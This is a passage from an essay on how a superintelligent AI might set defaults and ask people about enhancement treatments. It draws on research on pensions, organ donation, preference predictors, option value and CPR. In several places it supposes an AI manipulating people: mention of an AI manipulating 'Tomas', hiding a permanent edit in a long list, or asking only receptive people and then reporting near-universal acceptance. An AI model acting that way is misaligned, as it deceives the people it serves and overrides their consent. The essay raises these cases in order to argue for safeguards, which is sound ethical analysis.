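Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, tested the same idea with real registrations. They connected their software to the Massachusetts donor registry and asked 1,043 residents to review their donor status. Some could tick a box to change it, while others had to answer yes or no. Among the 377 who weren't yet donors, the yes-or-no question made no clear difference. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but it easily rules out one of 37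 points.

State records support the same conclusion. After California introduced its yes-or-no question in 2011, its registration rate was 2 to 5 points lower than expected from trends in other states. When Kessler and Roth combined California with New York and Hawaii, which had also changed their forms, the effect was almost exactly zero.

The pension and donor studies probably disagree because they compared different things. In the pension study, employees hired in 1997 had to deal with a question that those hired in 1998 could forget about. In the donor study, drivers renewing a licence saw the question under either wording and could register in seconds. Getting people to consider the question by a certain date seems to matter much more than the number of boxes on the form.

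Asking people again also added donors. Everyone in the Massachusetts experiment had been able to register when they got a licence or identity card. Yet 27 percent of those who weren't donors joined when the researchers asked, while fewer than 1 percent of existing donors left. Some may have joined because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

A badly designed question can produce refusals that nobody intended. From 1991, Texas required drivers to say yes or no to organ donation when they renewed their licences, and many had never considered it before. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Organ Donation* (2006), the system recorded undecided drivers as "no". Texas repealed the law in 1997 amid concern that the public knew too little about donation. Virginia asked everyone but didn't require an answer, and at first it recorded even blank responses as "no". In 2014, clerks in sixteen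 states, including Illinois, asked the question aloud, so what happened to someone who didn't answer could depend on the clerk.

A false "no" can do harm because other people rely on it. Kessler and Roth asked 803 people online whether relatives should donate the organs of someone who hadn't registered. About 38 percent said yes if the dead person had left a box blank, but only 27 percent if the person had ticked "no". These answers were also hypothetical, but if a man ticked "no" to the ageing treatment without much thought and later fell into a coma, his family might feel bound by his answer.

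### When a required decision beats a default

Carroll and colleagues also modeled when an employer should set a default and when it should require a decision. Each worker has a savings rate that suits her best. She starts at the default and loses something in every period until she switches to her best rate. The loss grows with the square of the distance between the two rates, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. Switching takes more effort on some days than others, so it can be sensible to wait for an easier day. But people also wait because they give too much weight to today's inconvenience.

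A simplified example shows how much harm this second kind of waiting can do. Suppose filling in a form takes a woman 10 units of effort, the wrong default harms her by 2 units a month, and she counts anything after today at half its value. Waiting until next month seems to her like a loss of 6 units (half of the combined 12), so she waits. Next month she makes the same comparison and waits again. After a year she has lost 24 units to avoid an effort of 10. If the default harmed her by 15 units a month, waiting would seem like a loss of 12.5, and she would fill in the form today.

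A slightly unsuitable default can therefore do more harm than a terrible one, because changing it never becomes urgent. In the full model, workers foresee their own procrastination and the effort of switching varies from day to day, so they eventually switch, but the slightly unsuitable default can still do more harm.

The employer in the model knows how much workers' needs vary, but not what each worker needs. Its best policy depends on that variation and on how badly people procrastinate:

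- If needs are similar and people procrastinate little, a default in the middle is best, because most people can stay near it.
- If needs vary widely and people procrastinate little, a default towards one end is best. People whom it suits badly leave at once, and the rest can wait for a convenient day.
- If needs vary widely and people procrastinate more, a required decision is best.
- If people procrastinate very badly, a required decision is best even when their needs are fairly similar.

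The model also assumes that workers know what suits them. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true of how much to save, since workers in one survey said, on average, that they should ideally save 14 percent of their income, close to what many experts recommend. It is much less true of how to invest the money, where people often choose badly and treat the default as advice. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest that employers ask workers how much they want to save and give them a default investment.

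An AI could divide decisions about the ageing treatment in the same way. Whether a man wants to stop ageing depends on what he wants from his life, so the AI should ask him. He probably has no useful opinion about the dose, so the AI can set a default for that. But it should preselect only details he would happily leave to a doctor. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a short form that let employees join a pension on preselected terms by ticking one box. The form raised participation by 10 to 20 percentage points, and it worked equally well whether the preselected contribution was 2, 3 or 4 percent of pay, so people who want a simple form may accept whatever terms come with it.

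### The three treatments in the model

The yearly tablet fits the model fairly well. Some people would value a better memory and others would rather let things fade, but many in both groups would leave the letter unanswered. That favours asking people to choose, although so little is at stake that a busy person might not want to be asked every year.

Putting off a decision about the ageing treatment does permanent damage. Under the model, giving the treatment by default would be best if nearly everyone wanted it, but people disagree about whether a very long life is good. Because people procrastinate, many who would rather grow old would live on for decades under an opt-out default, while many who want to live would age and die under an opt-in one. Asking everyone to choose early, perhaps at 25, would prevent most of these mistakes.

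The model fits the permanent edit worst, because workers in the model can leave the default whenever they like, while the edit can't be undone. People who start without the edit can still request it later, so the AI has a reason to ask them but little reason to insist on a quick answer.

The model also treats every disagreement as a difference in needs. Someone who thinks it is wrong to halt ageing would object to the treatment on moral grounds, not because it suited her slightly badly, as a savings rate might. Being asked would help her mainly because she could say no and the AI would have to respect it. Under a default, the AI couldn't tell from her silence that she objected.

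### People who would rather not choose

Sunstein objects that requiring people to choose can be as paternalistic as choosing for them. People may want to leave a decision to someone else because they lack the knowledge, fear making a mistake, find the subject painful or have more important things to do. Mill's argument that people know their own interests best should then apply to their decision not to choose as well. An AI is being paternalistic if it makes a woman choose against her wishes because it thinks deciding is good for her.

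The objection depends on why the AI insists on a choice. A state that makes drivers answer a question about organ donation is trying to help patients who need transplants, so Sunstein doesn't count that as paternalism. The tablet and the ageing treatment mainly affect the person who takes them, so the AI couldn't easily give a similar reason. Simplified active choosing answers much of the objection, because she can ask for the default. But Sunstein concedes that she must still answer a question she might have preferred not to be asked.

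One reply is that some decisions are too important to be made by default. Sunstein himself says that people may be unable to sign away choices about central features of their lives, and mentions votes, religious convictions and marriage. Choices about changing how a person reasons or how long she lives plausibly belong with these, though a choice about improving her memory for a year probably doesn't.

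This reply gives the AI a reason not to treat silence as a yes, but no reason to punish anyone for staying silent. Similarly, a woman's silence doesn't count as accepting a marriage proposal, but she doesn't have to answer every proposal by a deadline. Sunstein also distinguishes people who choose to leave a decision to someone else from people who haven't chosen. A woman who tells the AI to decide about the tablet for her has used her freedom to choose, but if she has only ignored its letters, the AI doesn't know whether she wants it to decide.

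### What asking costs

Asking everyone takes up everyone's time. In the earlier example of 1,000 people and the tablet, if everyone answered and got what they wanted, the tablet would be worth $105,000 to them in total, before subtracting the trouble of answering. If answering really cost each of them $250, they would be $145,000 worse off overall, and either default would be better. If the form took a minute and they merely dreaded it, asking would beat opt-out ($60,000) and opt-in ($80,000). Asking is the best of the three as long as answering really costs less than about $31 a person.

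A superintelligence might also invent thousands of treatments. If it developed 2,000 a year and people spent three minutes deciding on each, they would spend 100 hours a year, or two and a half working weeks. At an hour each, deciding would be a full-time job. Some people would rather not hear about most of the treatments, since having an option can leave a person worse off.

The AI would therefore have to ask only about treatments that matter a great deal and divide opinion, or that people would be worse off for delaying. It could list the rest in a catalogue and provide them on request. People could also answer for a whole group of treatments at once, for example by accepting anything that wears off within a year. But whoever draws up the groups has a lot of influence over the answers. An AI could slip the permanent edit into a long list of harmless improvements, so it should always ask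 about the edit separately.

### A workable questionnaire

Following the pension firm's example, the AI could add its questions to paperwork that people already complete, such as the form for a yearly check-up, and send reminders before a deadline. Reminders alone may do little. Carroll and colleagues studied 1,503 employees who hadn't joined their company's retirement plan and were sent a survey about retirement saving. In the next four months, 3.3 percent of those who answered the survey joined the plan, compared with 3.7 percent of those who didn't answer. The AI should also send information well in advance, so that nobody first hears of the edit at a clinic's front desk, the way many Texans first considered organ donation at the licence office.

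**How often to ask** is harder to decide, because repeated questions can wear people down. If 27 percent of refusers said yes each time the AI asked, as in Massachusetts, 79 percent of the original refusers would have said yes at least once after five rounds. The true figure would probably be lower, because the people most open to persuasion would accept first. But an AI that kept asking only the refusers would gain acceptances without checking whether the earlier ones still held. It should ask both groups about the tablet equally often. Asking people again is no use once they have had the edit, so the AI should raise the edit again with a refuser only if she has agreed to that.

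The AI should accept "yes", "no", "not yet" and "decide for me" as answers, and record each separately. The Institute of Medicine cites research in which people without a clear preference, when forced to choose, tended to pick whatever seemed safer or easier to justify. "Not yet" lets them avoid a refusal they don't mean. People who give that answer should remain untreated for the moment and choose the date on which the AI will ask again.

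### People who never reply

Some people will ignore even a well-designed questionnaire, so the AI still needs a default for them, as Sunstein accepts. The pension firm's default was to leave the 5 percent who never returned the form out of the plan. In a country of 50 million adults, the same share would be 2.5 million people.

The firm hadn't publicised what would happen to people who didn't reply. An AI that followed the publicity principle would have to, and some people would then let the deadline pass because the default suited them. More than 5 percent might therefore fail to reply, and they would include people who were content with the default as well as people who had never opened the letter.

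The rule for the tablet and the edit can be to leave people untreated if they don't reply. A rule for the ageing treatment is harder to set because waiting does harm. The AI should telephone a man who hasn't replied, and then send someone to his door. If he still says nothing, he has had a much better chance to object than someone who missed one letter. But he might be undecided, opposed or unable to face the subject. If the AI leaves him alone, he will keep ageing, and if it treats him, it will alter the body of someone who never agreed.

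## Can a default be fitted to each person?

An AI could predict what each person would choose and set her default to match. Fewer people would then have a default they would not have chosen than if everyone had the same one, and the predictions could also guide what to do about people who never reply. But even accurate predictions can lead to treating many of the people who would have refused, and correctly predicting that someone would agree is not the same as having her permission. Using predictions to decide whom to ask, and when, is easier to justify than using them to decide whom to treat.

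### From data to a default

For Ruth the bookkeeper and the yearly tablet, a personalised default would work like this:

1. The AI gathers data about her, such as her age, habits, past choices and answers to questions.
2. It finds people who resemble her and have already made a considered choice about the tablet, and predicts her choice from theirs.
3. If it predicts that she would say yes, she gets the tablet at her next clinic visit unless she refuses. If it predicts a no, she gets nothing unless she asks.
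4. If she overrides the default, the AI changes it and adjusts its predictions for people like her.

In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, the legal scholars Porat and Strahilevitz (2014) proposed defaults fitted to each person for contracts, wills and much else. They begin with people who die without a will. Research found that 55 percent of married fathers but only 34 percent of married mothers leave everything to their spouse, yet the law usually divides both estates by the same rule. A rule that took account of sex, wealth, health and the children's ages would follow more people's wishes, and fewer people would need to pay a lawyer to write a will.

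They also suggest paying a million Americans, whom they call "guinea pigs", to study the options and choose carefully. Everyone else's defaults would be the choices of the guinea pigs most like them. People could see and correct the profile that determined their defaults.

In 2013 Sunstein called personalised defaults "the wave of the future". He thought their appeal depended on how much people differ, how good the information about them is, and whether they can trust whoever sets the defaults. The more people differ, the worse a single default serves them. In the model by Carroll and colleagues, an employer whose workers differ widely should make them decide for themselves. A well-fitted default would instead start each person close to what suits them, without taking up their time.

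### How well can anyone predict a choice?

Doctors face this problem when a patient can't speak for herself. They usually ask a relative what she would have wanted, and relatives get it wrong in about a third of cases. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about themselves and about hypothetical treatments, then use the correlations to estimate what a particular patient would want. Rid and Wendler thought the predictor would do at least as well as relatives for the average person.

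Starke and colleagues built the first version that uses machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used only demographic data, another added information of the kind found in medical records, and a third included more about personal preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best was right 70.6 percent of the time. How impressive this is depends on how evenly people were divided. If 65 percent wanted resuscitation, for example, guessing "yes" for everyone would be right 65 percent of the time.

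Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal objected that statistics about other people are the wrong basis for decisions about a patient. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a language model trained on the patient's own writing, records and answers to questions, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They had not finished or formally tested a full prototype when they replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital had adopted any patient preference predictor 18 years after the first proposal.

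There is more evidence about "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave a language model the transcripts and some of each person's survey answers, and asked it to predict the rest. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins.

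| What the prediction used | Park: answers matched | Peng: accuracy | Peng: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No facts about the individual | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Detailed personal data | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | – | – |

Peng and colleagues' accuracy score gives credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833, so even random guessing does fairly well. The correlation measures whether the twins of people with unusually high answers also gave high answers, and a correlation of 0.20 is weak. Knowing 500 facts about a person barely improved accuracy over knowing her age, sex, income and other basic details.

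Park and colleagues' results are much better. Their best simulation without special training closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. A model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2 percent. The two studies' results probably differ because of what participants were asked. Park and colleagues mostly predicted survey answers about politics, religion, family and similar subjects, on which a long interview provides a lot of information, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately tried unfamiliar tasks. When Park and colleagues' participants played economic games for real money, the detailed data didn't improve predictions at all. Accepting a tablet is also a choice with consequences, so success with survey answers may not carry over.

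One widely quoted figure makes digital twins seem more accurate than they are. Earp and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 85 percent from an earlier version of Park's study, but Peng and colleagues explain that this is the simulation's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers. With the newer figures, the same calculation gives 92 percent for the best untrained simulation and 75 percent for guessing the most common answer.

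A superintelligence would surely predict people's preferences better than any of these systems. But some people's answers change within two weeks, and some of those people may have no settled preference to predict.

### Who ends up with the wrong default

Suppose 700 of 1,000 people would want the yearly tablet if the AI asked them, 300 would refuse it, and everyone keeps the default they are given. The first predictor in the table is correct for 95 percent of the willing and 78 percent of the unwilling, while the cautious predictor is correct for 86 percent and 99 percent.

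| Default | Willing people left out | Unwilling people treated | Total misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet for everyone | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| No tablet for anyone | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| First predictor | 35 | 66 | 101 |
| Cautious predictor | 98 | 3 | 101 |

Giving everyone the tablet misplaces 300 people. The first predictor misplaces 101, or about 10 percent of everyone, but it still treats 66 of the 300 people who would have refused (22 percent). The cautious predictor is exactly as accurate on average but treats only three of those 300.

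Average accuracy hides this because the willing outnumber the unwilling and so count for more in the average. If 95 percent of people wanted the tablet, treating everyone would be 95 percent accurate despite being wrong about everyone who objected. An architect should therefore report accuracy separately for the willing and the unwilling.

The AI must also decide how much worse it is to treat an unwilling person than to leave out a willing one. Suppose it puts the probability that Ruth wants the tablet at p, and counts an unwanted dose as k times as bad as a missed one. The expected harm is k(1 − p) if it treats her and p if it doesn't, so it should treat her only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). That threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90 percent if an unwanted dose is nine times as bad. Better data would improve the AI's estimate of p, but k is a moral judgement,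 and the people who will live with the mistakes should have a say in it.

A predictor that learns from similar people will also tend to be wrong about anyone who disagrees with them, such as the one member of an enthusiastic family who would rather forget things. Peng and colleagues found that their twins relied on stereotypes and varied less than real people did. A dissenter may already find it harder to say no than her relatives do, and the predictor would set her default to the option she doesn't want.

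### A correct prediction is not permission

Even if the AI correctly predicted what everyone would choose, it would not have anyone's permission. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, which discusses tools for predicting the preferences of children and adults, describes two steps in deciding on a patient's behalf. Someone works out what the patient would have chosen, then assumes that doctors should do it. The assumption makes sense for an unconscious adult because nobody can ask her. For adults who can decide, the article says doctors should be guided by their wishes.

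*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* repeats the complaint that predictions from race, age or social class threaten a patient's autonomy because they don't reflect her own values. A personalised model based on Ruth's diary instead of census data avoids that complaint by using better evidence about her. The difficulty remains, though, because the model still only predicts what Ruth would say, and she is able to answer for herself.

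The best reply is that some rule has to cover people who never answer, and a rule based on their probable wishes seems better than one that ignores them. This works well when every possible rule has similar moral standing, as with inheritance, where a dead man's money must go to someone and the law may as well guess whom he would have picked. It works less well when one option is to leave a living person's body alone. Porat and Strahilevitz accept that some protections may be so basic that only an explicit waiver should remove them, whatever the statistics suggest about a particular person. Their example is a landlord's duty to provide a home fit to live in, and a person's right not to have her brain altered is at least as basic as that.

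Prediction could instead help people give permission. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that an AI could draft a person's advance directive, which she would correct and approve while still able to. Ruth could correct and approve an AI's draft of a standing instruction about the tablet in the same way. But the draft would itself act as a default, because tired people sign forms that someone else has filled in. The AI should therefore leave the most important answers blank.

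### Treatments nobody has tried

Past behaviour may reveal little about how a person would respond to something new. The AI could learn from Ruth's shopping that she likes cheap laptops, but nothing she has bought shows whether she wants to live for three hundred years. Porat and Strahilevitz's guinea pigs could read about such a life but would have no experience of it.

People also work out what they want while they are thinking about a decision. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them by working through five scenarios. Nine changed at least one stated preference. One lowered two ratings, for the pain and the cost they would accept, from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario. The study was very small, but it suggests that a profile made before someone has thought about a treatment may record a view they would soon abandon.

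When critics raised similar doubts about medical predictors, Earp and colleagues replied that relatives also rely on old memories and often guess badly. That is a fair defence of a tool for unconscious patients. For an enhancement default, however, the alternative is usually to ask the person herself, and a predictor that guesses her wishes better than her husband does may still be less accurate than her own answer.

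This objection should weaken as people gain experience of the tablet. After ten years, the AI would know how thousands of people like Ruth had felt about taking it, and she could try a single dose. Experience of the ageing treatment would take much longer to gain, because nobody can report on a third century of life until they have lived it.

### Predictors that learn from their own defaults

A predictor trained on what people did can mistake the effect of a default for a preference. In the earlier example, 45 percent of the 1,000 people wanted the tablet. An AI trained on the opt-out records would conclude that 90 percent wanted it, and one trained on the opt-in records would conclude that 20 percent did, even if each matched its own records perfectly.

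Correcting the predictor after opt-outs doesn't solve this, because people report only the mistakes that bother them enough to fill in the form. In that example, 100 people would send back refusals and 450 others would take a tablet they didn't want. The AI would count those 450 as successes and enrol more people like them the following year. Builders of medical predictors face the same choice of what to learn from. In a BMJ blog post, a group planning a resuscitation predictor at a university hospital asked whether the predictor should predict the instruction in a patient's file or the one the patient would have wanted.

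Porat and Strahilevitz's guinea pigs are paid to choose and have no default to fall back on, which is a good remedy for inertia. But the arrangements people grew up with can still influence what they want. Most married American women, for example, take their husbands' surnames. Porat and Strahilevitz reject a default based on sex alone because they share the legal scholar Elizabeth Emens's concern that a sexist custom may have shaped this preference. They are more open to a default based on many characteristics. It would predict women's preferences more accurately, but the custom could still be influencing those preferences.

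After a year on the tablet, people may prefer a better memory partly because they are used to it, just as Californian electricity customers preferred the service they already had. To measure this effect, the AI could recruit guinea pigs from towns where the tablet was the default and from towns where it wasn't. If similar people in the two groups chose differently, the default had probably shaped what they wanted, and a prediction based on either group alone would be suspect.

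### Profiles and past selves

The information that lets an AI predict Ruth's choice could also help it change it. If the AI knows she would refuse the tablet, it probably knows which letters she leaves unopened, and that is all it would need to manipulate her as it did Tomas. Porat and Strahilevitz think a government may tailor truthful warnings to people's personalities, for example to persuade more of them to leave before a hurricane. That seems right for a hurricane, but the tablet is not an emergency, and people reasonably disagree about it.

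One safeguard is to keep the data away from whoever wants to influence her. Earp and colleagues point out that a predictor can run on local computers without sending out personal data. This helps only if the AI that writes the letters doesn't hold a similar profile, and outsiders would have to check that. People should also have to opt in to profiling. Porat and Strahilevitz cite an American law that let banks share customers' financial information unless the customers objected, and only about one in 200 did. They would accept a system in which everyone starts with the general default and can ask for a personal one.

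Profiles can also hold people to views they used to have. Porat and Strahilevitz reply that adult personality is quite stable. They cite a study that followed people from age 33 to 42, in which the average correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.85 for men and 0.78 for women. But they acknowledge that the correlation is much lower over several decades, and that some studies found only 0.20 to 0.38 for some traits. A correlation of 0.38 means that the earlier score accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in the later one. Stability over nine years may be enough to set a default for a yearly tablet, but a profile made at forty would be a poor guide to whether someone still wanted the ageing treatment at two hundred.

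They would also let people reject their profiles. Someone who decides to live differently after a divorce or bankruptcy could ask for the general default instead. That protects people who know they have changed and say so. To protect the others, the AI would need to discard old data and ask them again.

### Predicting whom to ask

Most of these problems shrink if the AI uses predictions only to decide whom to ask and when, and never to decide whom to treat. Porat and Strahilevitz come close to this. They think tailoring the information people receive is less objectionable than tailoring their defaults, and they suggest asking a person to choose when the guinea pigs most like her disagree.

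In the example of 1,000 people, the first predictor would then send the question to the 731 people it predicted would say yes. The 66 of them who were unwilling would each lose only a few minutes, because they could answer "no" or ignore the question and get no tablet either way. The 35 willing people it missed would have to find the tablet in the catalogue, which is a real loss, but they could still have it as soon as they asked.

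Prediction would also save people time. If the AI invented 2,000 treatments a year, asking a person about only the 40 she seemed most likely to want would take her two hours instead of 100.

Choosing whom to ask still gives the AI influence. It could ask only people who were likely to accept, catch them in a receptive mood, and announce that nearly everyone it asked had said yes. So it should also put each question to a random sample of people, whatever it predicts about them. Their answers would show how many willing people it was missing, and would let it learn from more than the choices of people it had picked. Auditors should also check that it asks people when they are rested and able to think.

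Everyone should be asked about the permanent edit and the ageing treatment, because failing to ask about either could have too serious an effect on a person's life. For the ageing treatment, the AI could use predictions of what people would choose to decide whom to telephone first. If a sixty-year-old man has often said that he hopes to see the next century but hasn't answered the letter asking whether he wants the treatment, the AI should call him today, and leave him untreated until he says yes.

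## What changes when the result cannot be undone?

An opt-out corrects a mistake only if opting out gives people back what they had. A pension scheme can return most of the money it takes, but a clinic can't reverse a permanent edit, so it should never edit someone because she failed to reply. But leaving people untreated can also be permanent, since a man who dies of old age while the AI waits for his answer can never accept the ageing treatment. Hospitals reason similarly when they try to restart the heart of any patient who hasn't refused, and that default has made some deaths slower and more painful.

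### Why a late refusal works for a pension

Suppose Ruth ignores two letters in January. In June she discovers that her employer has enrolled her in a pension and that the clinic has given her the edit, neither of which she wanted. She can leave the pension, the money she has paid in is still hers, and her employer could compensate her for any delay in getting it, but refusing the edit in June won't undo it.

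The pension is costly to reverse. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, because people can restore many things, including some forests, if they spend enough. A rich AI could therefore pay to reverse many of its mistakes. But the edit is physically irreversible, so no amount of money would undo it.

Permanence alone does not justify special caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein points out, and in a sense so is everything else, since a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. The edit is more worrying because it is a large change and because money is a poor substitute for what the edit replaces. Sunstein says people who mourn an extinct species have lost something they never valued the way they value money, and Ruth might say the same about the way she used to think.

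A change can also remove the wish to reverse it. After the edit, Ruth might be glad of it and turn down a reversal even if someone invented one. Her gladness would be weak evidence that the default had served her well, as is any approval that a policy helps to produce. Ordinary psychology may add to the effect, since in experiments by Frey (1981), people generally had a stronger preference for information that supported their choice after irreversible decisions than after reversible ones.

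### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why an irreversible choice needs a stronger justification than a reversible one. Arrow and Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to let loggers clear a virgin redwood forest. The officials can't get the forest back once it is cleared, but if they refuse, they can still change their minds when they know more about what it is worth.

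An ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses this advantage. It replaces the uncertain future benefits with their average and picks the option with the higher total, as if nobody would learn anything later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having done this himself. Option value is the difference between choosing after the facts are in and choosing on the averages:

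option value = average of the best choices − best of the average choices

The value of keeping an option open while learning more is never negative, because someone who learns more can always make the choice she would have made anyway. It doesn't depend on disliking risk, but it does require that the benefits are uncertain, that the uncertainty will shrink with time, and that at least one option is irreversible. In Henry's version, a person who expects to learn more before her later choices should take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this with investment decisions in a laboratory and found strong support for it.

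Suppose a permanent treatment is worth +100 to a woman if it suits her and −100 if it doesn't. The probability that it suits her is 0.6, and going without is worth 0. She will learn later whether it suits her.

- Treating her now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, because she will accept only if the treatment suits her.

The option value is 40. An architect who compared only treating her now with never treating her would choose treatment, since 20 is more than 0, and would miss the better plan of waiting.

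Suppose the treatment also prevents death, and she has a probability d of dying before the answer arrives. If dying first counts as 0, waiting is worth 60(1 − d), so treating her now is better only if d is greater than two thirds.

| Treatment | Treating now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 20 | 60 |
| Reversible as soon as the answer arrives | 60 | 60 |
| Permanent, and the answer is right only 80 percent of the time | 20 | 40 |
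| Permanent and prevents death, d = 30 percent | 20 | 42 |
| Permanent and prevents death, d = 70 percent | 20 | 18 |
| Reversible and prevents death, d = 30 percent | 60 | 42 |

The example assumes that the probabilities are known, that treatment works as well later as it does now, and that waiting has no other drawback. It leaves out any harm she suffers before a reversal. It also counts dying as no worse than living on untreated, which is the hardest assumption to accept. If dying first counted as −100, treating her now would be better whenever d was above 25 percent.

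The right decision about a permanent treatment that prevented death would therefore depend heavily on age. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the yearly risk of death for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries at 0.05 to 0.08 percent. Such a person could wait ten years with less than a 1 percent risk of dying first. A ninety-year-old with a yearly risk of 15 percent would have a 62 percent chance of dying within six years and 68 percent within seven. She should wait if the answer was six years away, but not if it was seven. If dying counted as −100, she should wait one year but not two.

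### Who finds out first

Waiting is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the case where people learn only by making the irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, and finds that the argument for waiting can then disappear.

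The permanent edit combines both situations. If volunteers accept it first, everyone else can learn from them whether edited people reason better and whether they become lonely or restless. This is a good reason not to edit people who haven't replied, since they can learn from the volunteers without giving anything up permanently.

But Ruth also needs to know whether the edit would suit *her*, and other people's experience may be a poor guide to that. In the example, waiting was worth 40 because the answer was right 80 percent of the time. If it were right only 60 percent of the time, waiting would be worth 20, the same as treating her now. Even then the AI would gain nothing by hurrying, and it would still lack her permission.

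### When doing nothing is the irreversible choice

The ageing treatment reverses the usual advice about caution, because people can stop it later but can't undo the ageing that happens without it. In the last row of the table, treating her now is worth 60 and waiting is worth 42, because treatment now keeps both options open. With a treatment like this, it is better to start now if there is any chance that she will die while waiting.

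Economists have met the same difficulty with climate change. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that money spent on controlling emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that occurs while governments wait for better science may also be irreversible. Sunstein says that regulators often have to deal with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and that the decision then depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

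Bostrom applies this reasoning to the decision to build superintelligence. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation. If she waits for a safer method, she stays exposed to the disease, and he notes that 170,000 people die every day. In his model, it is best to act soon if safety is improving either very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays make sense when safety is improving at a moderate rate. The same would be true of waiting for better evidence about a treatment.

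In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter objects that the paper's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a planner schedule her operation. The objection is even stronger against a default for the ageing treatment, because a clinic can treat one person and not her neighbour, while a single decision about building superintelligence would affect everybody and so can't follow each person's wishes. The calculation shows what a person who valued the outcomes in this way would be wise to choose, but not that the AI may choose for her.

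### Why hospitals try to restart the heart

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) uses chest compressions and artificial breathing to keep blood moving after the heart has stopped. In many countries, hospital staff must attempt it unless the patient's records contain an order against it. *A critical review of the factors leading to cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Georgiou and Georgiou, 2019) describes CPR as unusual in American medicine because doctors need consent to withhold it, when they normally need consent to treat a patient.

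The case for this default is much like the last row of the table. The patient is unconscious, her brain will be damaged within minutes, and nobody has time to find out what she wants. She dies if staff wrongly do nothing, but if they wrongly revive her, she or her family may be able to refuse further treatment. The American Heart Association gave another reason in its 2010 guidelines: few criteria accurately predict when continuing will be futile.

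In the early 1960s, doctors used CPR selectively, mostly on patients whose hearts had stopped for a reversible reason, such as a reaction to an anaesthetic. Two of its founders wrote in 1965 that "the patient must be salvable". Hospitals then trained more staff and set up emergency teams, cities taught the public, and doctors feared lawsuits if they withheld it. Within a few years, CPR had become the default, and hospital staff were attempting it on everyone whose heart stopped there, including people in the last days of a fatal illness.

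Some of those people suffered badly. Georgiou and Georgiou cite a 1968 report about a 68-year-old doctor dying of cancer. A hospital team revived him several times against his wishes and prolonged his agony. Hospitals responded in the 1970s with formal "do not resuscitate" orders, but CPR remained the default for anyone without one.

*Slow Codes are symptomatic of ethically and legally inappropriate CPR policies* (McLennan, Bak and Knochel, 2025) reports that about 14 percent of patients who receive CPR in hospital survive to go home, and that a third to a half of these survivors have a new moderate or severe impairment. It also cites a 2012 British evaluation that judged CPR futile or against the patient's interests in 85 percent of cases. Some clinicians respond with a "slow code", a deliberately late or half-hearted attempt, which deceives the family and may deny the patient a real chance.

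Nearly all of these patients would have died without CPR, so a survival rate of 14 percent doesn't discredit the default. But that average combines people with good prospects and people with almost none. The 85 percent figure also depends on what counts as futile, and McLennan and colleagues concede that doctors have no agreed definition. They would let clinicians judge at the time whether CPR is appropriate. Critics of such judgements reply that a few more days may matter enormously to a dying person, and that she should decide whether to try for them.

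Asking patients earlier would reduce the need to guess what they want. A British guideline, *Palliative and supportive care in head and neck cancer*, advises making decisions about CPR in advance for this reason. But Scott Halpern's trials found that preselected options on advance care forms influence what seriously ill patients choose.

The use of the ageing treatment most like resuscitation after cardiac arrest is still treating a patient in a long coma. If doctors halt her ageing, she can decide when she wakes whether to restart it. They should halt it unless she had refused beforehand or the treatment would only prolong her suffering. The comparison doesn't extend to a healthy man who hasn't answered his letter, because the AI has time to ask him.

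The history of CPR also shows how such a default could spread. CPR was first the rule for patients with reversible problems and then became the rule for everyone, and according to Georgiou and Georgiou, doctors often don't discuss it with patients. A rule that halted ageing in coma patients could spread in the same way to people who were merely slow to reply.

### Children and the open future

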